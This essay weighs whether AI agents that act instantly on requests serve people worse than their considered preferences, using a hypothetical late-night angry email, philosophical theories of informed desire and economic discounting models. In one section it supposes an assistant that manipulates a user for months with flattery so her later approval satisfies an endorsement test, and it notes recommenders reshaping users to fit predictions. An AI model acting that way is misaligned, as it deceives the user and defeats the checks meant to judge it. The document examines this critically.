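# Does acting on requests at once serve people worse than their considered preferences?

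## What happens between wanting something and getting it

An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks for a person as well as answering questions. If it has access to the person's accounts, it can send email, fill in forms, book travel and pay for goods, often within seconds or minutes of a request. But people often want one thing when they ask and something else after they have thought about it. Economists, psychologists and philosophers have long studied such changes of mind, and legislators have written delays and cancellation rights into the law. Does an agent that acts on a request at once serve the person worse than one that leaves time for second thoughts? If so, when should it slow the person down?

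An immediate preference is what a person wants at the moment of asking or choosing, before any pause. A considered preference is what the same person wants after having time, information and thought. People hold both of these at some point, whereas an idealized preference is what a person would want under hypothetical conditions such as full information and clear reasoning. A request gives an assistant only a stated preference, which is what the person says they want, and the assistant cannot tell from the words alone how much thought the person gave it.

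### An angry email, written twice

In a hypothetical case, Ruth reads a message at 11:30 p.m. from her manager, who has given a colleague the project she ran for a year.

Without an assistant, Ruth opens her laptop and types a reply. It takes twenty minutes because she has to find the words and search an old thread to get a date right. Around midnight she rereads it, cuts a sentence about the manager's own record, puts it back, and decides she is too tired to judge. She saves the draft and goes to bed. By morning most of the anger has gone. Over coffee a colleague mentions that the client had asked for the change. Ruth deletes the draft and writes four lines asking for a meeting.

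With an agent, she asks her phone to tell him that he has taken credit for her work all year, and to copy in the team. The agent finds the addresses and the date, writes the message and asks whether to send it. She taps yes, forty seconds after she started. In the morning the colleague tells her the same thing about the client, but by then eleven people have read the email.

In the second version, the agent produced what Ruth asked for, without error and with her permission, so nothing failed by the ordinary standards of software. If something went wrong, it was that she no longer had the twenty minutes and the night she had in the first version.

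With different details, though, waiting could leave Ruth worse off or make no difference. Perhaps the manager really has been taking credit for years, and Ruth has softened every complaint by breakfast. Perhaps objections were due by midnight. Or she might wake up, read the draft and send it unchanged, in which case her immediate and considered preferences were the same and she gained nothing by waiting.

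### What the gap can do

Waiting overnight helped Ruth in several ways. She had time to reread the draft and think about it, her emotion subsided, and she learned something new from the colleague's remark about the client. Desires can also fade when there is no strong emotion behind them, as when someone sees a jacket in an advertisement at night and has forgotten it by lunch. Ruth's wish to have the whole team watch may have been like this. Sometimes a delay also gives a new preference time to form. At half past eleven, Ruth had no view on whether she wanted to stay in the job. If she finds by morning that she would rather leave, she has not reversed an earlier preference.

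These effects depend on different conditions. Thinking takes attention more than time. Ten minutes of attention may be enough, whereas a person can watch television all night without thinking about the decision. Anger seems to work the opposite way, since it can fade while a person sleeps, and going over the insult again may prolong it. Whether new information turns up depends on what happens in the meantime, or on whether anyone looks for it.

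A fast agent can preserve some benefits of delay more easily than others. It could search Ruth's inbox for a message from the client and show it to her in a few seconds, so she had the colleague's news before she sent anything. It could also ask what she hopes the manager will do next, which might start her thinking. It is much harder to see what an agent could do in a few seconds to replace a night's sleep.

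### Waiting periods, delivery delays, withdrawal and prompts

People who want to put time back into a decision have four instruments, and discussions of "cooling off" often run them together.

A waiting period is a required gap between learning of a choice and being allowed to make it. Ruth's mail program would hold any message to her manager until eight in the morning, then prompt her to decide again whether to send it, with the benefit of any rest or reflection overnight.

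A delivery delay is a gap between making a choice and receiving what one chose. Ruth decides to send her message at half past eleven at night, and it reaches her manager at eight the next morning. If she cannot cancel it, she cannot change her mind in the morning. The delay can still affect her decision at night, because she knows he won't read the message until morning, and much of the appeal of sending it may have been that he would read it that night.

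A right of withdrawal lets a buyer cancel a purchase or contract without penalty for a period afterwards. The buyer can still choose as quickly as before and reconsider later. This works for a jacket, which the shop can take back, but hardly for an email that the manager has already read.

A prompt ("Send this message?") or a small effort, such as typing a word to confirm, has no fixed duration. The person may stop for an hour or tap straight through. Twitter tried a prompt that asked people to read an article before they shared it. Smashing Magazine's *Using Friction As A Feature In Machine Learning Algorithms* (2023) relays the company's own figures, according to which people who saw the prompt opened articles 40% more often, and some then decided not to share. A prompt can evidently change what people do without making them wait. But Twitter's prompt pointed people to something they hadn't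 read, whereas a confirmation box around Ruth's email shows her what she has just asked for. The 40% figure also doesn't measure whether people were happier later with what they shared.

Two delays of the same length can have different effects, depending on what happens when they end. Suppose a mail program holds late-night messages until eight in the morning. If it then sends them unless the writer cancels, it combines a delivery delay with a chance to back out, and the email goes out even if the writer oversleeps. If it sends nothing until the writer confirms again, it imposes a waiting period, and oversleeping leaves the email unsent. "Friction", meaning any added time, effort or question between a request and its fulfilment, covers both designs and a one-second prompt as well, so anyone citing evidence that "friction works" needs to check which kind the researchers tested.

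### Agents that buy and send

Agents that could do what Ruth's did reached millions of consumers in the autumn of 2026. Meta launched an agent called Muse in September. Meta (2026) says it can send email, book travel, fill out forms and negotiate on a person's behalf, and keep working after the person closes the app. More than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up accounts in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). OpenAI introduced its own agents, called Dots, also in September. They first came with a $100-a-month plan, but on 2 December OpenAI opened them to subscribers who pay $20, according to Forlini's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026). A dot can browse the web, send emails and make purchases if the user grants it the necessary access.

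Both companies have put checks between a request and the action. Muse asks before it sends an email or buys something, though Engadget's *Meta reveals its AI agent* notes that it completes "low-risk" tasks without approval. Ortiz (2026) explains in *Dots opens up* that purchases through Wallet, a payment feature in ChatGPT, need the user's approval, and that a new activity view lets users stop or redirect what their dots are doing. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) also describes custom rules that users can set and a separate check before a dot acts.

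Ruth can approve a prompt like this in a second, while she is still angry, and nothing makes her wait. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists emails and purchases among the actions by connected apps that may need extra review. It also describes an "Allow all actions" setting, available for some apps and accounts, that lets supported actions go ahead without further prompts. OpenAI warns that this setting carries elevated risk. For shopping, Muse offers something close to a right of withdrawal, because its payment service, Link, provides free returns and a return guarantee on eligible purchases, but nothing similar covers Ruth's email.

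Agents remove the work that used to come before the click, such as drafting an email, searching for a date, comparing prices and filling in a checkout form. Sending an email took only a second before agents existed, but writing it took longer, and people could change their minds in that time. Nobody designed this work as a safeguard. It was a nuisance, and engineers who remove a nuisance have no particular reason to ask what other effects it had.

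These agents also act unprompted. Muse can turn a recipe video saved on Instagram into a grocery list, and Ortiz's dot began sending her observations when all she had done was set it up. An offer can therefore arrive before the person wants anything, which matters most when they have yet to form a preference. In a Ukrainian report on Meta's October earnings call, *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів*, Syzov (Сизов, 2026) wrote that Meta plans to keep Muse free for most users and take a percentage of the sales made through it. That gives Meta a commercial incentive to act early, because it earns nothing when someone loses interest before buying.

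### The argument in steps

The worry about Ruth's email generalizes into an argument with four premises.

1. For some requests, a person's immediate preference differs from their considered preference.
2. Time between a request and its fulfilment helps people reach their considered preference.
3. Assistants that act on request shorten or remove that time.
4. Serving a person well includes serving their considered preference.

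Therefore, other things being equal, an assistant that acts at once on the requests in premise 1 serves people worse than one that gives them time.

Premise 1 is almost certainly true of some requests, but it matters how many and which. Finding out requires records of what the same people choose or say at once and later. Regret alone is weak evidence for the premise, since people also regret purchases for reasons that no amount of prior thought would have revealed.

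The best evidence for premise 2 comes from experiments that randomly assign who has to wait. Economic models predict which kind of delay should change a choice. Laws that impose delays show what happens at scale, though a law usually changes other things at the same time. Trials that add friction to AI assistants come closest to Ruth's situation. Premise 2 could fail even where premise 1 holds, for example if Ruth spent the night writing a crueller version.

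Product design and usage data are relevant to premise 3. The approval prompts weaken it only slightly, for the reasons already given. A more serious doubt is that an agent that drafts in ten seconds leaves its user the rest of the evening to think, if the user wants to. The premise is least open to doubt when a single request covers both drafting and sending.

No experiment can settle premise 4, because it is a claim about what it means to serve someone. The premise is deliberately modest, since the word "includes" allows immediate preferences to count too. Opponents will say that an assistant that holds back Ruth's email because of what she may want tomorrow is paternalistic, meaning that it overrides or steers her choice for her own good.

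Even if all four premises hold, they do not yet justify slowing anyone down. Most requests are for things like dish soap and dentist appointments, where people's immediate and considered preferences are the same and a delay only wastes time. The case for a pause depends on whether an assistant can distinguish requests like Ruth's email from routine ones, and on how much its wrong guesses harm everyone.

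The way developers train assistants gives some reason to expect them to favour immediate preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, a developer has a model write two or more responses to the same prompt and asks people which is better. The developer then trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements. Commonly, theاprobability that a rater prefers response A to response B is modelled as 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), where r_A and r_B are the reward model's scores for the two responses. The developer then adjusts the assistant to produce high-scoring responses, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Raters typically judge soon after reading, so they state preferences that are mostly immediate. A rater who compares a well-written furious email with a suggestion to sleep on it never learns what Ruth thought at breakfast.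 But the rater is not angry, and may be following guidelines that favour restraint, so RLHF won't necessarily favour what Ruth wanted at half past eleven.

### A different complaint about ease

Zohar, Bloom and Inzlicht (2026) make a better-known criticism of effortless AI in *Against frictionless AI*, using much of the same vocabulary. They define friction as the experience of difficulty while pursuing a goal, and argue that it builds skill, meaning and relationships. They cite evidence that people who use AI recall their own work poorly, acquire fewer skills and do worse when the help is removed. In their view, meaning increases with effort only up to a point, then declines, and washing machines removed drudgery that taught people little. AI differs, they think, because it targets intellectual work and can remove nearly all of the effort. They discuss timing across stages of life, arguing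 that students need the struggle more than experienced workers do, but they don't discuss the hours before an act.

The complaints about lost time and lost effort call for different remedies. If an agent held Ruth's dictated email until morning, she would have time to reconsider it but would learn nothing about writing. She would put in the effort but lose the time to reconsider if the agent made her type every word and then sent the email at midnight. If Ruth thinks for a week and still wants an agent to write her wedding speech, the argument from considered preferences gives no reason to object, though Zohar and colleagues might well object. For the same reason, their evidence on recall and skill neither strengthens nor weakens premises 1 and 2.

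Other writing on friction is more relevant to the argument about time. The review *Loneliness by Design* reports Kemper's criticism that frictionless interfaces remove opportunities to pause and reflect. It also describes Chen and Schmidt's proposal for "positive friction", small points of resistance that designers add on purpose. The interview *The Case for Cognitive Speed Bumps* recommends design that slows decisions down so that people, and especially groups, act with more awareness. These are proposals, and experiments would have to show whether slowing people down in this way brings them closer to what they want on reflection, a question premise 2 leaves open.

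Effort and time overlap when people write, because writing is often how they find out what they think. Ruth was thinking as well as working during her twenty minutes at the keyboard, when she cut a sentence and put it back. An agent that holds her dictated message overnight gives her time to reconsider it, but doesn't replace the thinking she did while writing.

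## Whether considered preferences deserve more weight than immediate ones

Premise 4 in the argument about Ruth's email is the value claim that serving a person well includes serving their considered preference. Many philosophers have defended a stronger claim, that what is good for someone depends on what they would want if they were well informed and thinking clearly, whatever they want now. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, credits John Stuart Mill with helping to inspire this idea, and counts Henry Sidgwick, Richard Brandt, John Rawls and Peter Railton among those who developed or endorsed it.

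These theories concern idealized preferences, which differ from considered ones. Ruth is calmer at breakfast than she was at midnight and knows one more fact, but she is still far from fully informed. If the theories are right, they support her breakfast preference only to the extent that a night's rest and a colleague's remark moved her closer to the ideal.

### Four tests for Ruth's email

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) adapts an idea from Sidgwick, which Rawls calls deliberative rationality. On this account, a person's good depends on the plan they would choose after carefully reviewing all the relevant facts and imagining what it would be like to carry out each plan. Rawls assumes that they reason without error and aren't mistaken about what they really want. In Ruth's case, the relevant facts include the client's request, so she would hardly choose a plan that involved blaming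 her manager for it.

Rawls distinguishes this objectively rational plan from a subjectively rational one, which is the best a person can do with the information they have. Suppose Ruth had to object by midnight and could not have learned about the client before then. Sending the email might have been subjectively rational, in which case Rawls would say she had no reason to reproach herself when she learned more. Her change of mind in the morning would be evidence of bad luck rather than a bad decision.

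Rawls doesn't tell people to deliberate about everything. They should stop when the likely improvement in the plan no longer justifies the time and effort of more thinking. He finds "nothing irrational in an aversion to deliberation itself", so long as the person accepts the consequences. The aversion becomes irrational when it leads to misadventures that the person would later concede they should have thought ahead to avoid. Under this rule, Ruth should buy dish soap almost without thinking, but should probably spend more than forty seconds on an accusation that eleven people will read.

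Another of his principles, postponement, is directly relevant to assistants. Other things equal, people who may later want one of several things and are unsure which should keep the alternatives open. If Ruth waits, she can still send her email in the morning, but once her manager has read it she can't take it back. This gives her a reason to wait even if her judgment will be no better in the morning than at midnight. The reason weakens or disappears if waiting also closes off an option, as it would with a midnight deadline.

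Brandt tested single desires, whereas Rawls tested whole plans. Sennett explains in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires* that Brandt imagined confronting a desire with relevant information repeatedly, as vividly as possible and at an appropriate time. He called this cognitive psychotherapy, though it leaves out much of what therapists do. Nobody may use their prestige, evaluative language, rewards, punishments or artificially induced states such as relaxation to change the desire. Brandt counted a desire as rational if it would survive this procedure and irrational otherwise.

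Learning the facts easily changes people's desires for things they want only as a means to something else. If Ruth wants to copy in the team because she thinks it will get her project back, she will stop wanting to when she learns that it won't. But she may want to see her manager squirm for its own sake. That desire might disappear once she has vividly pictured the client's request and her colleagues opening the email. If it persisted after she had pictured all such facts, Brandt would have to call it rational. Sennett thinks this discredits Brandt's definition, because the desires of a compulsive eater or an alcoholic who fully understands the dangers would also count as rational. Brandt accepted that some desires firmly learned in childhood resist any amount of information and so qualify as rational. Sennett suggests a third category, non-rational, for desires that facts neither weaken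 nor strengthen.

Brandt's ban on induced relaxation also makes his test hard to use in support of sleeping on a decision. Sleep isn't artificial, but it can change what Ruth wants without confronting her with any facts. If her anger simply faded overnight, she didn't go through anything like Brandt's procedure. He could approve of her waiting overnight only if being calm let her take in the facts better.

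In Railton's version, the ideal self is an adviser. In a passage quoted in Metapsychology's *Facts, Values, and Norms*, he gives an actual person, A, full information and unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and calls the result A+. The test is what A+ would want A to want, which may differ from what A+ wants for himself. A fully informed Ruth already knows why the project moved, so she doesn't need a meeting about it, but she would still want the actual Ruth, who doesn't know, to ask for one. The fully informed Ruth would also allow for the actual Ruth's weaknesses, and might want her to close the laptop if another hour of drafting would only produce something crueller. Railton's account still draws criticism, most recently in Zhuang's *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* (2025).

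Harry Frankfurt started from conflict within a person rather than missing information. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), he described desires about other desires, as when a smoker craves a cigarette and also wants not to give in to the craving. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026), a paper on how AI systems change what people want, cites him for the idea of higher-order preferences about which motivations should govern action. Ruth may want to humiliate her manager and also want not to act from spite. She has both desires at half past eleven, so she doesn't have to wait to form the second, though she may need a moment to notice it.

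Higher-order desires don't always favour restraint. If Ruth always softens her complaints by morning, she may wish she were someone who spoke up, and that higher-order desire supports sending the midnight email despite her morning caution. It also isn't obvious that a desire should take priority just because it is about another desire. Ruth's wish not to be spiteful might come from conscience or from years of being afraid of her manager.

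### Why informed desires should count for more

David Enoch's *Why Idealize?* (2005) challenges any theory that ties a person's good to what they would want under ideal conditions. Sobel explains the challenge with Enoch's example of a watch. It makes sense to check a watch's battery before relying on it, because the time is a fact that the watch can get wrong. If the watch's reading determined the time, every reading would be right, and a new battery would not make the watch more accurate.

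Enoch thinks defenders of informed desire are in a similar position. They believe that Ruth's desires make things good for her, so her good is not an independent fact that she could get wrong by following those desires. This makes it hard to explain why her desires should be improved before they are consulted. If defenders answer that informed desires are a better guide to what is good for her, then something other than desire must be making it good, and they have given up the theory. They could go back to Ruth's actual desires, but those plainly lead her astray. Enoch allows an exception for philosophers who openly set out to revise the ordinary concept of value.

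Sobel replies that there is an independent fact to get right, but it is a fact about the option, not about its value. He gives the example of a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers have the person cleanse their palate between flavours, make sure the person is equally hungry each time and vary the order. They need no view about which flavour ought to win, because they only want the person to find out what each one tastes like. Sobel argues that, similarly, a desire formed on false information is for the option as the person wrongly imagines it, not as it really is.

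Enoch did not accept this, and the exchange continued in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. But in the narrower case of Ruth's email, Sobel's reply explains well why the colleague's news should count. At midnight Ruth wanted to expose a manager who had taken her project for no good reason. No email could do that, because the client had asked for the change.

The reply gives much less support to a delay that supplies no information. The person who had forgotten the advertised jacket by lunch had known its price, its colour and how often they would wear it. Their desire faded, but they hadn't been wrong about anything. Sobel's argument therefore gives no reason to prefer their indifference at lunch to their enthusiasm the night before. People also forget things they would have enjoyed, so forgetting the jacket doesn't show that the wish mattered little.

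Anger falls between these cases. Sidgwick, whom Sobel quotes, wanted people to have a forecast of each option that was "emotional as well as intellectual". If anger kept Ruth from imagining how she would feel when she walked into the office the next day, then cooling down improved her forecast, and her calmer preference deserves more weight. But if she imagined that moment accurately at midnight and still wanted to send the email, then by morning her mood had changed but her understanding hadn't improved, and it isn't clear why her calmer preference should get more weight. Being calm can also keep her from seeing some things, such as how badly someone has treated her.

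### Whether full information leads to one answer

Sobel attacked idealization before he defended it against Enoch. In the 1990s he, Connie Rosati and Don Loeb argued that nobody could have an accurate forecast of every life open to them, an objection David Velleman had also raised. Sobel's example is a first kiss. A person who wanted to compare all their possible first kisses would have to experience them one after another, but after the first they would no longer be someone who had never been kissed. Some experiences depend on not having had others, so nobody can know them all from a single viewpoint.

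Sobel still thought in 2009 that informed desire gave the most plausible account of well-being, though he granted that this problem and others remained. An assistant needs far less knowledge than that account requires. Ruth only had to compare sending an email with not sending it, and one more fact greatly improved that comparison, even if no version of her could know what all her possible careers would be like from the inside.

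Considered preferences can also depend on the order in which people learn things. Suppose Ruth will eventually read a persuasive book about exploitation at work and have a frank talk with her manager. If she reads the book first, she may hear his explanation as an excuse. If she talks to him first, she may find the book overwrought. Either order leaves her with the same information but different preferences. The book and the manager's explanation may both be accurate, so accuracy can't settle which preferences are the product of proper reflection.

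Perhaps Ruth herself could say which kind of reflection she trusts. Rosati, in Sobel's summary, proposed roughly that the desires that count are those a person would have under conditions that they find authoritative, at least when they are "sober and aware". The proposal suits everyday decisions, since many people already have views about when to trust themselves. Ruth might well say on a quiet Sunday that she shouldn't answer her manager late at night. But she could also be divided, and trust her anger more on some Sundays than on others. Asking what she would say after still more reflection doesn't solve the problem, because the same question arises about whether to trust that reflection.

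These doubts weaken a complete ranking of what is good for Ruth more than they weaken particular judgments about it. Whether she thinks she should stay in the job might depend on whether she read the book first or talked first, but either way she wouldn't want to accuse her manager of something he didn't do. When nearly every reasonable way of reflecting gives the same answer, it matters little which way is ideal.

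Another objection is that Ruth may not have settled preferences for anger, fatigue and a glowing screen to obscure. Talk of second thoughts often assumes that her true preference will appear once these distortions are gone, but the psychology that Kanwal and Tran review lends little support to this. People favour a medical treatment when they hear how many patients survive and turn against it when they hear how many die, though the numbers are equivalent. They also express different preferences depending on whether someone asks them to choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. Researchers in this tradition conclude that people often construct a preference when a question comes up, from whatever the situation makes prominent.

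If that is right, Ruth forms a new preference at breakfast, once the anger is gone, rather than uncovering one she had all along. Other things influence her by then, including the colleague's tone of voice and the prospect of seeing her manager in an hour. The objection is a strong one against anyone who claims to know what Ruth "really" wanted at midnight, but not against giving her until breakfast, since a considered preference needn't have existed any earlier.

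Some choices have no better option to discover, even for a perfectly clear-headed person. Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, discusses Chang's idea that two options can be "on a par", meaning that neither is better but they aren't equally good. His example is choosing between becoming a physician and becoming a philosopher. In Chang's view, a person can settle such a choice by committing to one option, which gives them a new reason to prefer it. Ruth's question about whether to leave her job may be like this. If so, more time could help her decide, but only by giving her a chance to commit to one option.

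### An hour later, a year later

Even if later preferences deserve more weight than immediate ones, they can keep changing. Ruth may feel triumphant an hour after sending the email and horrified the next morning. A month later she may defend what she wrote, and after a year she may barely remember it. An assistant that aims to satisfy her later preferences must choose which of them to satisfy.

One reason to pick the last one is that she has seen the most consequences by then, but living with a choice also changes how people value it. Kanwal and Tran describe research going back to the 1950s in which people came to value an option more after choosing it and the rejected option less, especially when they had been unsure at first. If Ruth defends the email a month later, her approval alone doesn't show whether she has learned that it was justified or has grown attached to it because it was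 hers.

Larger consequences make the difficulty worse. Suppose the email costs Ruth her job, she retrains as a teacher, and a year later she is glad she sent it. Suppose also that if she had deleted it, she would have stayed, won a promotion, and been just as glad she waited. Someone who asks only whether she will endorse the choice in a year would have to approve of both sending and deleting the email, and would have no basis for choosing between them at 11:30.

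L. A. Paul's work on transformative experience, which Villiger discusses, explains why Ruth can't easily resolve this in advance. People can learn what some experiences are like only by having them, and some of these experiences also change what people care about. Paul's best-known example is having a child. Someone who loves going out may prefer to stay at home after becoming a parent, and before the birth they can't know how parenthood will feel or how much their values will change. Villiger points out that decision theory doesn't specify how much weight to give future preferences relative to present ones.

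Rawls, by contrast, rejected the idea that a moment matters more because it is nearer or further away, so the present has no special authority, and neither does any later time, including the end of life. He proposed a principle of responsibility to self, under which people should adjust the claims of their selves at different times so that each self can affirm the plan. Ruth should be able to live with what she did at midnight, at breakfast and a year later.

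The principle works well for choices such as the email. Midnight Ruth can accept a short delay because she can still send the message in the morning, but breakfast Ruth can't accept a message that has already gone out. The principle helps less when a choice would change her values, because which selves have to agree then depends on what she chooses. For most of what people ask of an assistant, it is enough to go by the preference a person has after the initial emotion has passed and before the outcome has changed them. For an angry email, that may mean waiting until the next morning. For a house purchase it could take weeks, and for having a child there may be no such moment.

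### Approval that an assistant can manufacture

An assistant that stays with someone for years can influence the later self whose approval it needs. Kanwal and Tran model the problem by treating a person's preferences as something that changes along with the world. They write θ_t for the person's preferences at time t and τ for the whole course of events up to a final time T. One of their requirements, which they call reflective endorsement, is

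D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

where D measures how dissatisfied the person would be when looking back on τ with their final preferences θ_T, and ε is the amount of dissatisfaction the designers will tolerate. An assistant may only follow policies that meet the requirement.

The weakness of the test is that it depends on θ_T, which the assistant can affect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that D runs from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.3. The assistant sends Ruth's email at midnight. If her views then develop as they would have without the assistant, she looks back with a dissatisfaction of 0.6, and the policy fails. But if the assistant also spends the next few months showing her stories about managers who steal credit and praising her courage, her dissatisfaction drops to 0.1. The policy then passes, even though the email did the same harm and the assistant also manipulated her for months.

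Kanwal and Tran anticipate this, and reflective endorsement is only one of five constraints in their scheme. The assistant is meant to improve the person's well-being, which it has to estimate, and it must also not worsen factual errors in the beliefs that shape their preferences. A constraint on influence limits the distance between the person's preferences under the assistant's policy and their expected preferences under a baseline policy. That distance must stay below a fixed cap at every moment, and its total over time must stay within a budget.

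The cap also applies at the final moment, so when Ruth gives her verdict, her views can't have drifted far from what they would otherwise have been. That would probably rule out the months of flattery, but not a small push in a close case, where a slight change in her views could move D from just above ε to just below it. Nobody can observe her preferences directly, so the assistant also has to infer them, and an error in its estimates could hide its own influence.

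The designers must choose the baseline too. Kanwal and Tran suggest minimal intervention in some settings, and in education perhaps a human tutor. For Ruth, the baseline might be a life without an agent, in which she types for twenty minutes and goes to bed, or a life with some other fast agent, in which she has already sent a dozen such emails and grown used to the rows they cause. An assistant could look intrusive compared with one of these baselines and harmless compared with the other. Kanwal and Tran also concede that a baseline without intervention is a poor guide where someone's preferences would otherwise develop through addiction or discrimination.

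Kanwal and Tran build on work by Carroll and colleagues, who modelled AI systems whose actions can change the preferences people use to judge them. According to Kanwal and Tran, this work showed that familiar training methods favour preferences from different times. Systems that imitate people favour the preferences shown in early demonstrations, recommenders favour immediate engagement, and RLHF favours judgements made after an interaction, though typically only soon after.

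Carroll and colleagues considered a cautious rule that allows only policies at least as good as doing nothing according to every preference the person might come to have. The rule would stop an agent from sending Ruth's email, because by breakfast she would prefer that it had not been sent. But the rule treats inaction as neutral, so doing nothing always passes, even when her objection is due by midnight and she will lose the project if she stays silent. Kanwal and Tran think a system that followed the rule would often recommend doing nothing.

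Ordinary recommendation systems raise the same worry on a smaller scale. Villiger cites Sharadin's point that an algorithm can become more accurate either by predicting people better or by changing them to fit its predictions. If a streaming service keeps suggesting a type of film that a viewer only half likes, the viewer may come to like it, since repeated exposure tends to increase liking. The service's predictions then look better than they were. An assistant that predicts what its user would want on reflection could come to look accurate in the same way.

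### Giving time and predicting the result

Writers on AI alignment have to decide whether a system should aim at what people tell it to do, what they mean, what they would prefer or what is good for them. Ruth's instruction was to send the email, and she presumably intended to get some acknowledgement of her work. On reflection she preferred a meeting, and her interests may have been different again. Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition goes well beyond following instructions, since it would have an AI work out what people would want if, among other things, they were more the people they wished they were. Kanwal and Tran object that approaches which define an objective by reflection still treat it as fixed once someone has specified it. They cite Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) as part of a growing literature in which preferences depend on social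 setting and change through interaction.

An assistant that tries to act on Ruth's idealized preference faces nearly every problem described so far. The question of what she would want must have a definite enough answer, and the assistant must be able to find it without changing her. It also needs some authority to act on its answer when she has just said the opposite.

Villiger is sceptical about the finding, even though he assumes that the AI is unbiased and draws correct conclusions from its data. He thinks prediction works well for choosing a film, because there are millions of similar choices to learn from and a poor guess wastes an evening. Prediction gets harder as the options become less alike, and for transformative choices the necessary data may not exist. Suppose thousands of people had rated numerically how good it was to leave their job. These utility numbers have no natural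 zero or unit, so converting another person's number u to Ruth's scale takes a formula au + b. To find a and b, the assistant would need at least two outcomes whose value it knew on both scales, and Villiger doubts that there are any such outcomes. If Ruth's options are on a par, there is no standing preference to predict, and an assistant that mistakes her eventual commitment for one takes away a decision that was hers to make.

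An assistant could instead hold the email until morning and ask Ruth again, without having to predict her answer. Suppose a hundred people dictate messages like hers, and eighty would withdraw them after a night's sleep. An assistant that predicted this proportion correctly and quietly dropped all hundred messages would wrong the twenty who would have sent theirs unchanged. If it held all hundred and asked in the morning, those twenty could still send theirs, a night late. The delay could matter a great deal to someone with a midnight deadline, but Ruth and the assistant can at least foresee it.

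The assistant can also help people think while they wait. Villiger describes AI as a possible partner for reflection that asks questions and offers perspectives while the person works out what an option is worth to them. He argues that a consideration written by a language model can become a person's own reason if they recognize it as a reason and adopt it, but not if they simply do what the model recommends. Even a single question could steer Ruth, though, and an assistant that talks to her all night has far more influence over what she prefers at breakfast than one that only holds the message.

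Giving people time still requires assuming that the wait does no more harm than good, and that their second thoughts are better than their first often enough to justify it. Thinking sometimes makes choices worse. The length of the wait also favours what a person wants at one later time over what they want at another. Ruth could settle much of this herself by telling the assistant, on that quiet Sunday, to hold anything she writes to her manager after ten at night. The delay would then carry out her own preference, so the charge of paternalism would be much weaker.

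Without such an instruction, the assistant has to guess which requests to hold, and developers' rules have to address how far it may act on guesses about its users. But it only has to guess whether Ruth might change her mind. It can leave her to find out what she would decide instead and whether that would be better.

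## What economic models predict a delay will do

Whether holding Ruth's email until morning would change her decision depends on why she wanted to send it at midnight. Economists have several explanations for choices that people make in the moment and later reject, and they disagree about which kinds of delay would help.

### Steady discounting

In the oldest standard model, which Paul Samuelson introduced in 1937, a reward loses the same proportion of its value with each period a person waits. A reward t periods away counts for δ^t of its full value, where δ (delta) is a number between 0 and 1. Economists call this exponential discounting. If δ is 0.9 per day, a reward of 15 counts as 13.5 when it is one day away and 12.15 when it is two days away.

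Someone with this δ who can have 10 today or 15 tomorrow compares 10 with 13.5 and takes the 15. If both rewards are delayed by a day, the comparison is 9 with 12.15. Both values have shrunk by a tenth, so the person still takes the 15. People who discount this way never change their minds just because time has passed, so a waiting period only postpones what they would have chosen anyway. A delivery delay doesn't change their choice either, provided it delays both options equally.

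### Present bias

Many people are less consistent. *Temptation* (Reddinger, 2025) describes a hypothetical choice in which 82% of people preferred $50 at once to $55 in four weeks. When both payments were delayed by 26 weeks, only 37% still preferred the $50. Steady discounting can't explain the difference, because the payments were four weeks apart both times.

In 1997 David Laibson described this pattern by adding a number β (beta) to the older formula. A reward now counts in full, and a reward t periods away counts for

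β × δ^t

of its full value. Everything in the future takes the same extra cut, whether it is a day away or a year. A person has present bias if β is below 1.

Suppose β is 0.6 and δ is 1, so the discount depends only on whether a reward is immediate. The person can have 10 now or 15 tomorrow. The 10 counts as 10 and the 15 as 9, so they take the 10. Now suppose a delivery delay moves both rewards back a day, so the choice is between 10 tomorrow and 15 the day after. Neither reward is immediate, so the 10 counts as 6 and the 15 as 9, and they choose the 15 instead.

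With a waiting period, they hear about the offer today but can't choose until tomorrow, when the 10 will be available at once and the 15 a day later. While they wait, they prefer the 15 and may fully intend to choose it. But when they choose, the 10 is immediate, so it counts as 10 again and the 15 as 9, and they take the 10, as they would have done without the wait. Present bias therefore predicts that a waiting period won't help, although a delivery delay will.

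The same numbers fit Ruth's email if her satisfaction when her manager reads it is worth 10 and a tolerable working relationship the day after is worth 15. If her mail program delivers at eight in the morning, both are in the future when she decides at midnight, and she doesn't send it. If the program instead makes her wait until eight and then delivers at once, she compares 10 with 9 and sends it. The model doesn't allow for her calming down overnight, as one would expect her to, so her β is the same at breakfast. The prediction for delayed delivery also assumes that her satisfaction comes from her manager reading the email. If it comes from pressing "send", late delivery doesn't postpone it.

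Even a short delivery delay may work. *Waiting to Choose* (Imas, Kuhn and Mironova, 2022), a study of waiting periods, draws on work by McClure and colleagues to decide how long "now" lasts. In that earlier work, people showed present bias when they chose between rewards 0, 10 and 20 minutes away, but no detectable bias once every reward came ten minutes later. If purchases and emails work the same way, a ten-minute delay could be enough.

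People who know they have present bias may want to bind themselves in advance. If Ruth could make a binding choice while she waited, the wait would work like a delivery delay, because both outcomes would still be in the future when she chose. Her instruction on a quiet Sunday to hold late messages to her manager is such a commitment.

A right of withdrawal lets someone with present bias undo a purchase, but returning it usually takes effort now for money later. Suppose a buyer counts later effort and money at 60% of their value, and packing up a jacket takes 2 units of effort today and brings a refund worth 3 units tomorrow. The refund counts as only 1.8 today, so the buyer doesn't return the jacket. Returning it tomorrow seems worthwhile, because tomorrow's effort counts as only 1.2. The buyer plans each day to return it the next day, until the period runs out. If a courier collects the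 jacket and the effort falls to 1, the buyer still puts it off but returns it on the last day, when waiting is no longer possible and the refund, counted as 1.8, outweighs the effort.

In this model, a prompt that takes no effort to answer has no effect. If the effort of typing a confirmation lowers the value of the immediate reward from 10 to 8.5, the person waits for the later reward of 15. But the effort also deters people from sensible choices that require it when the options are close in value.

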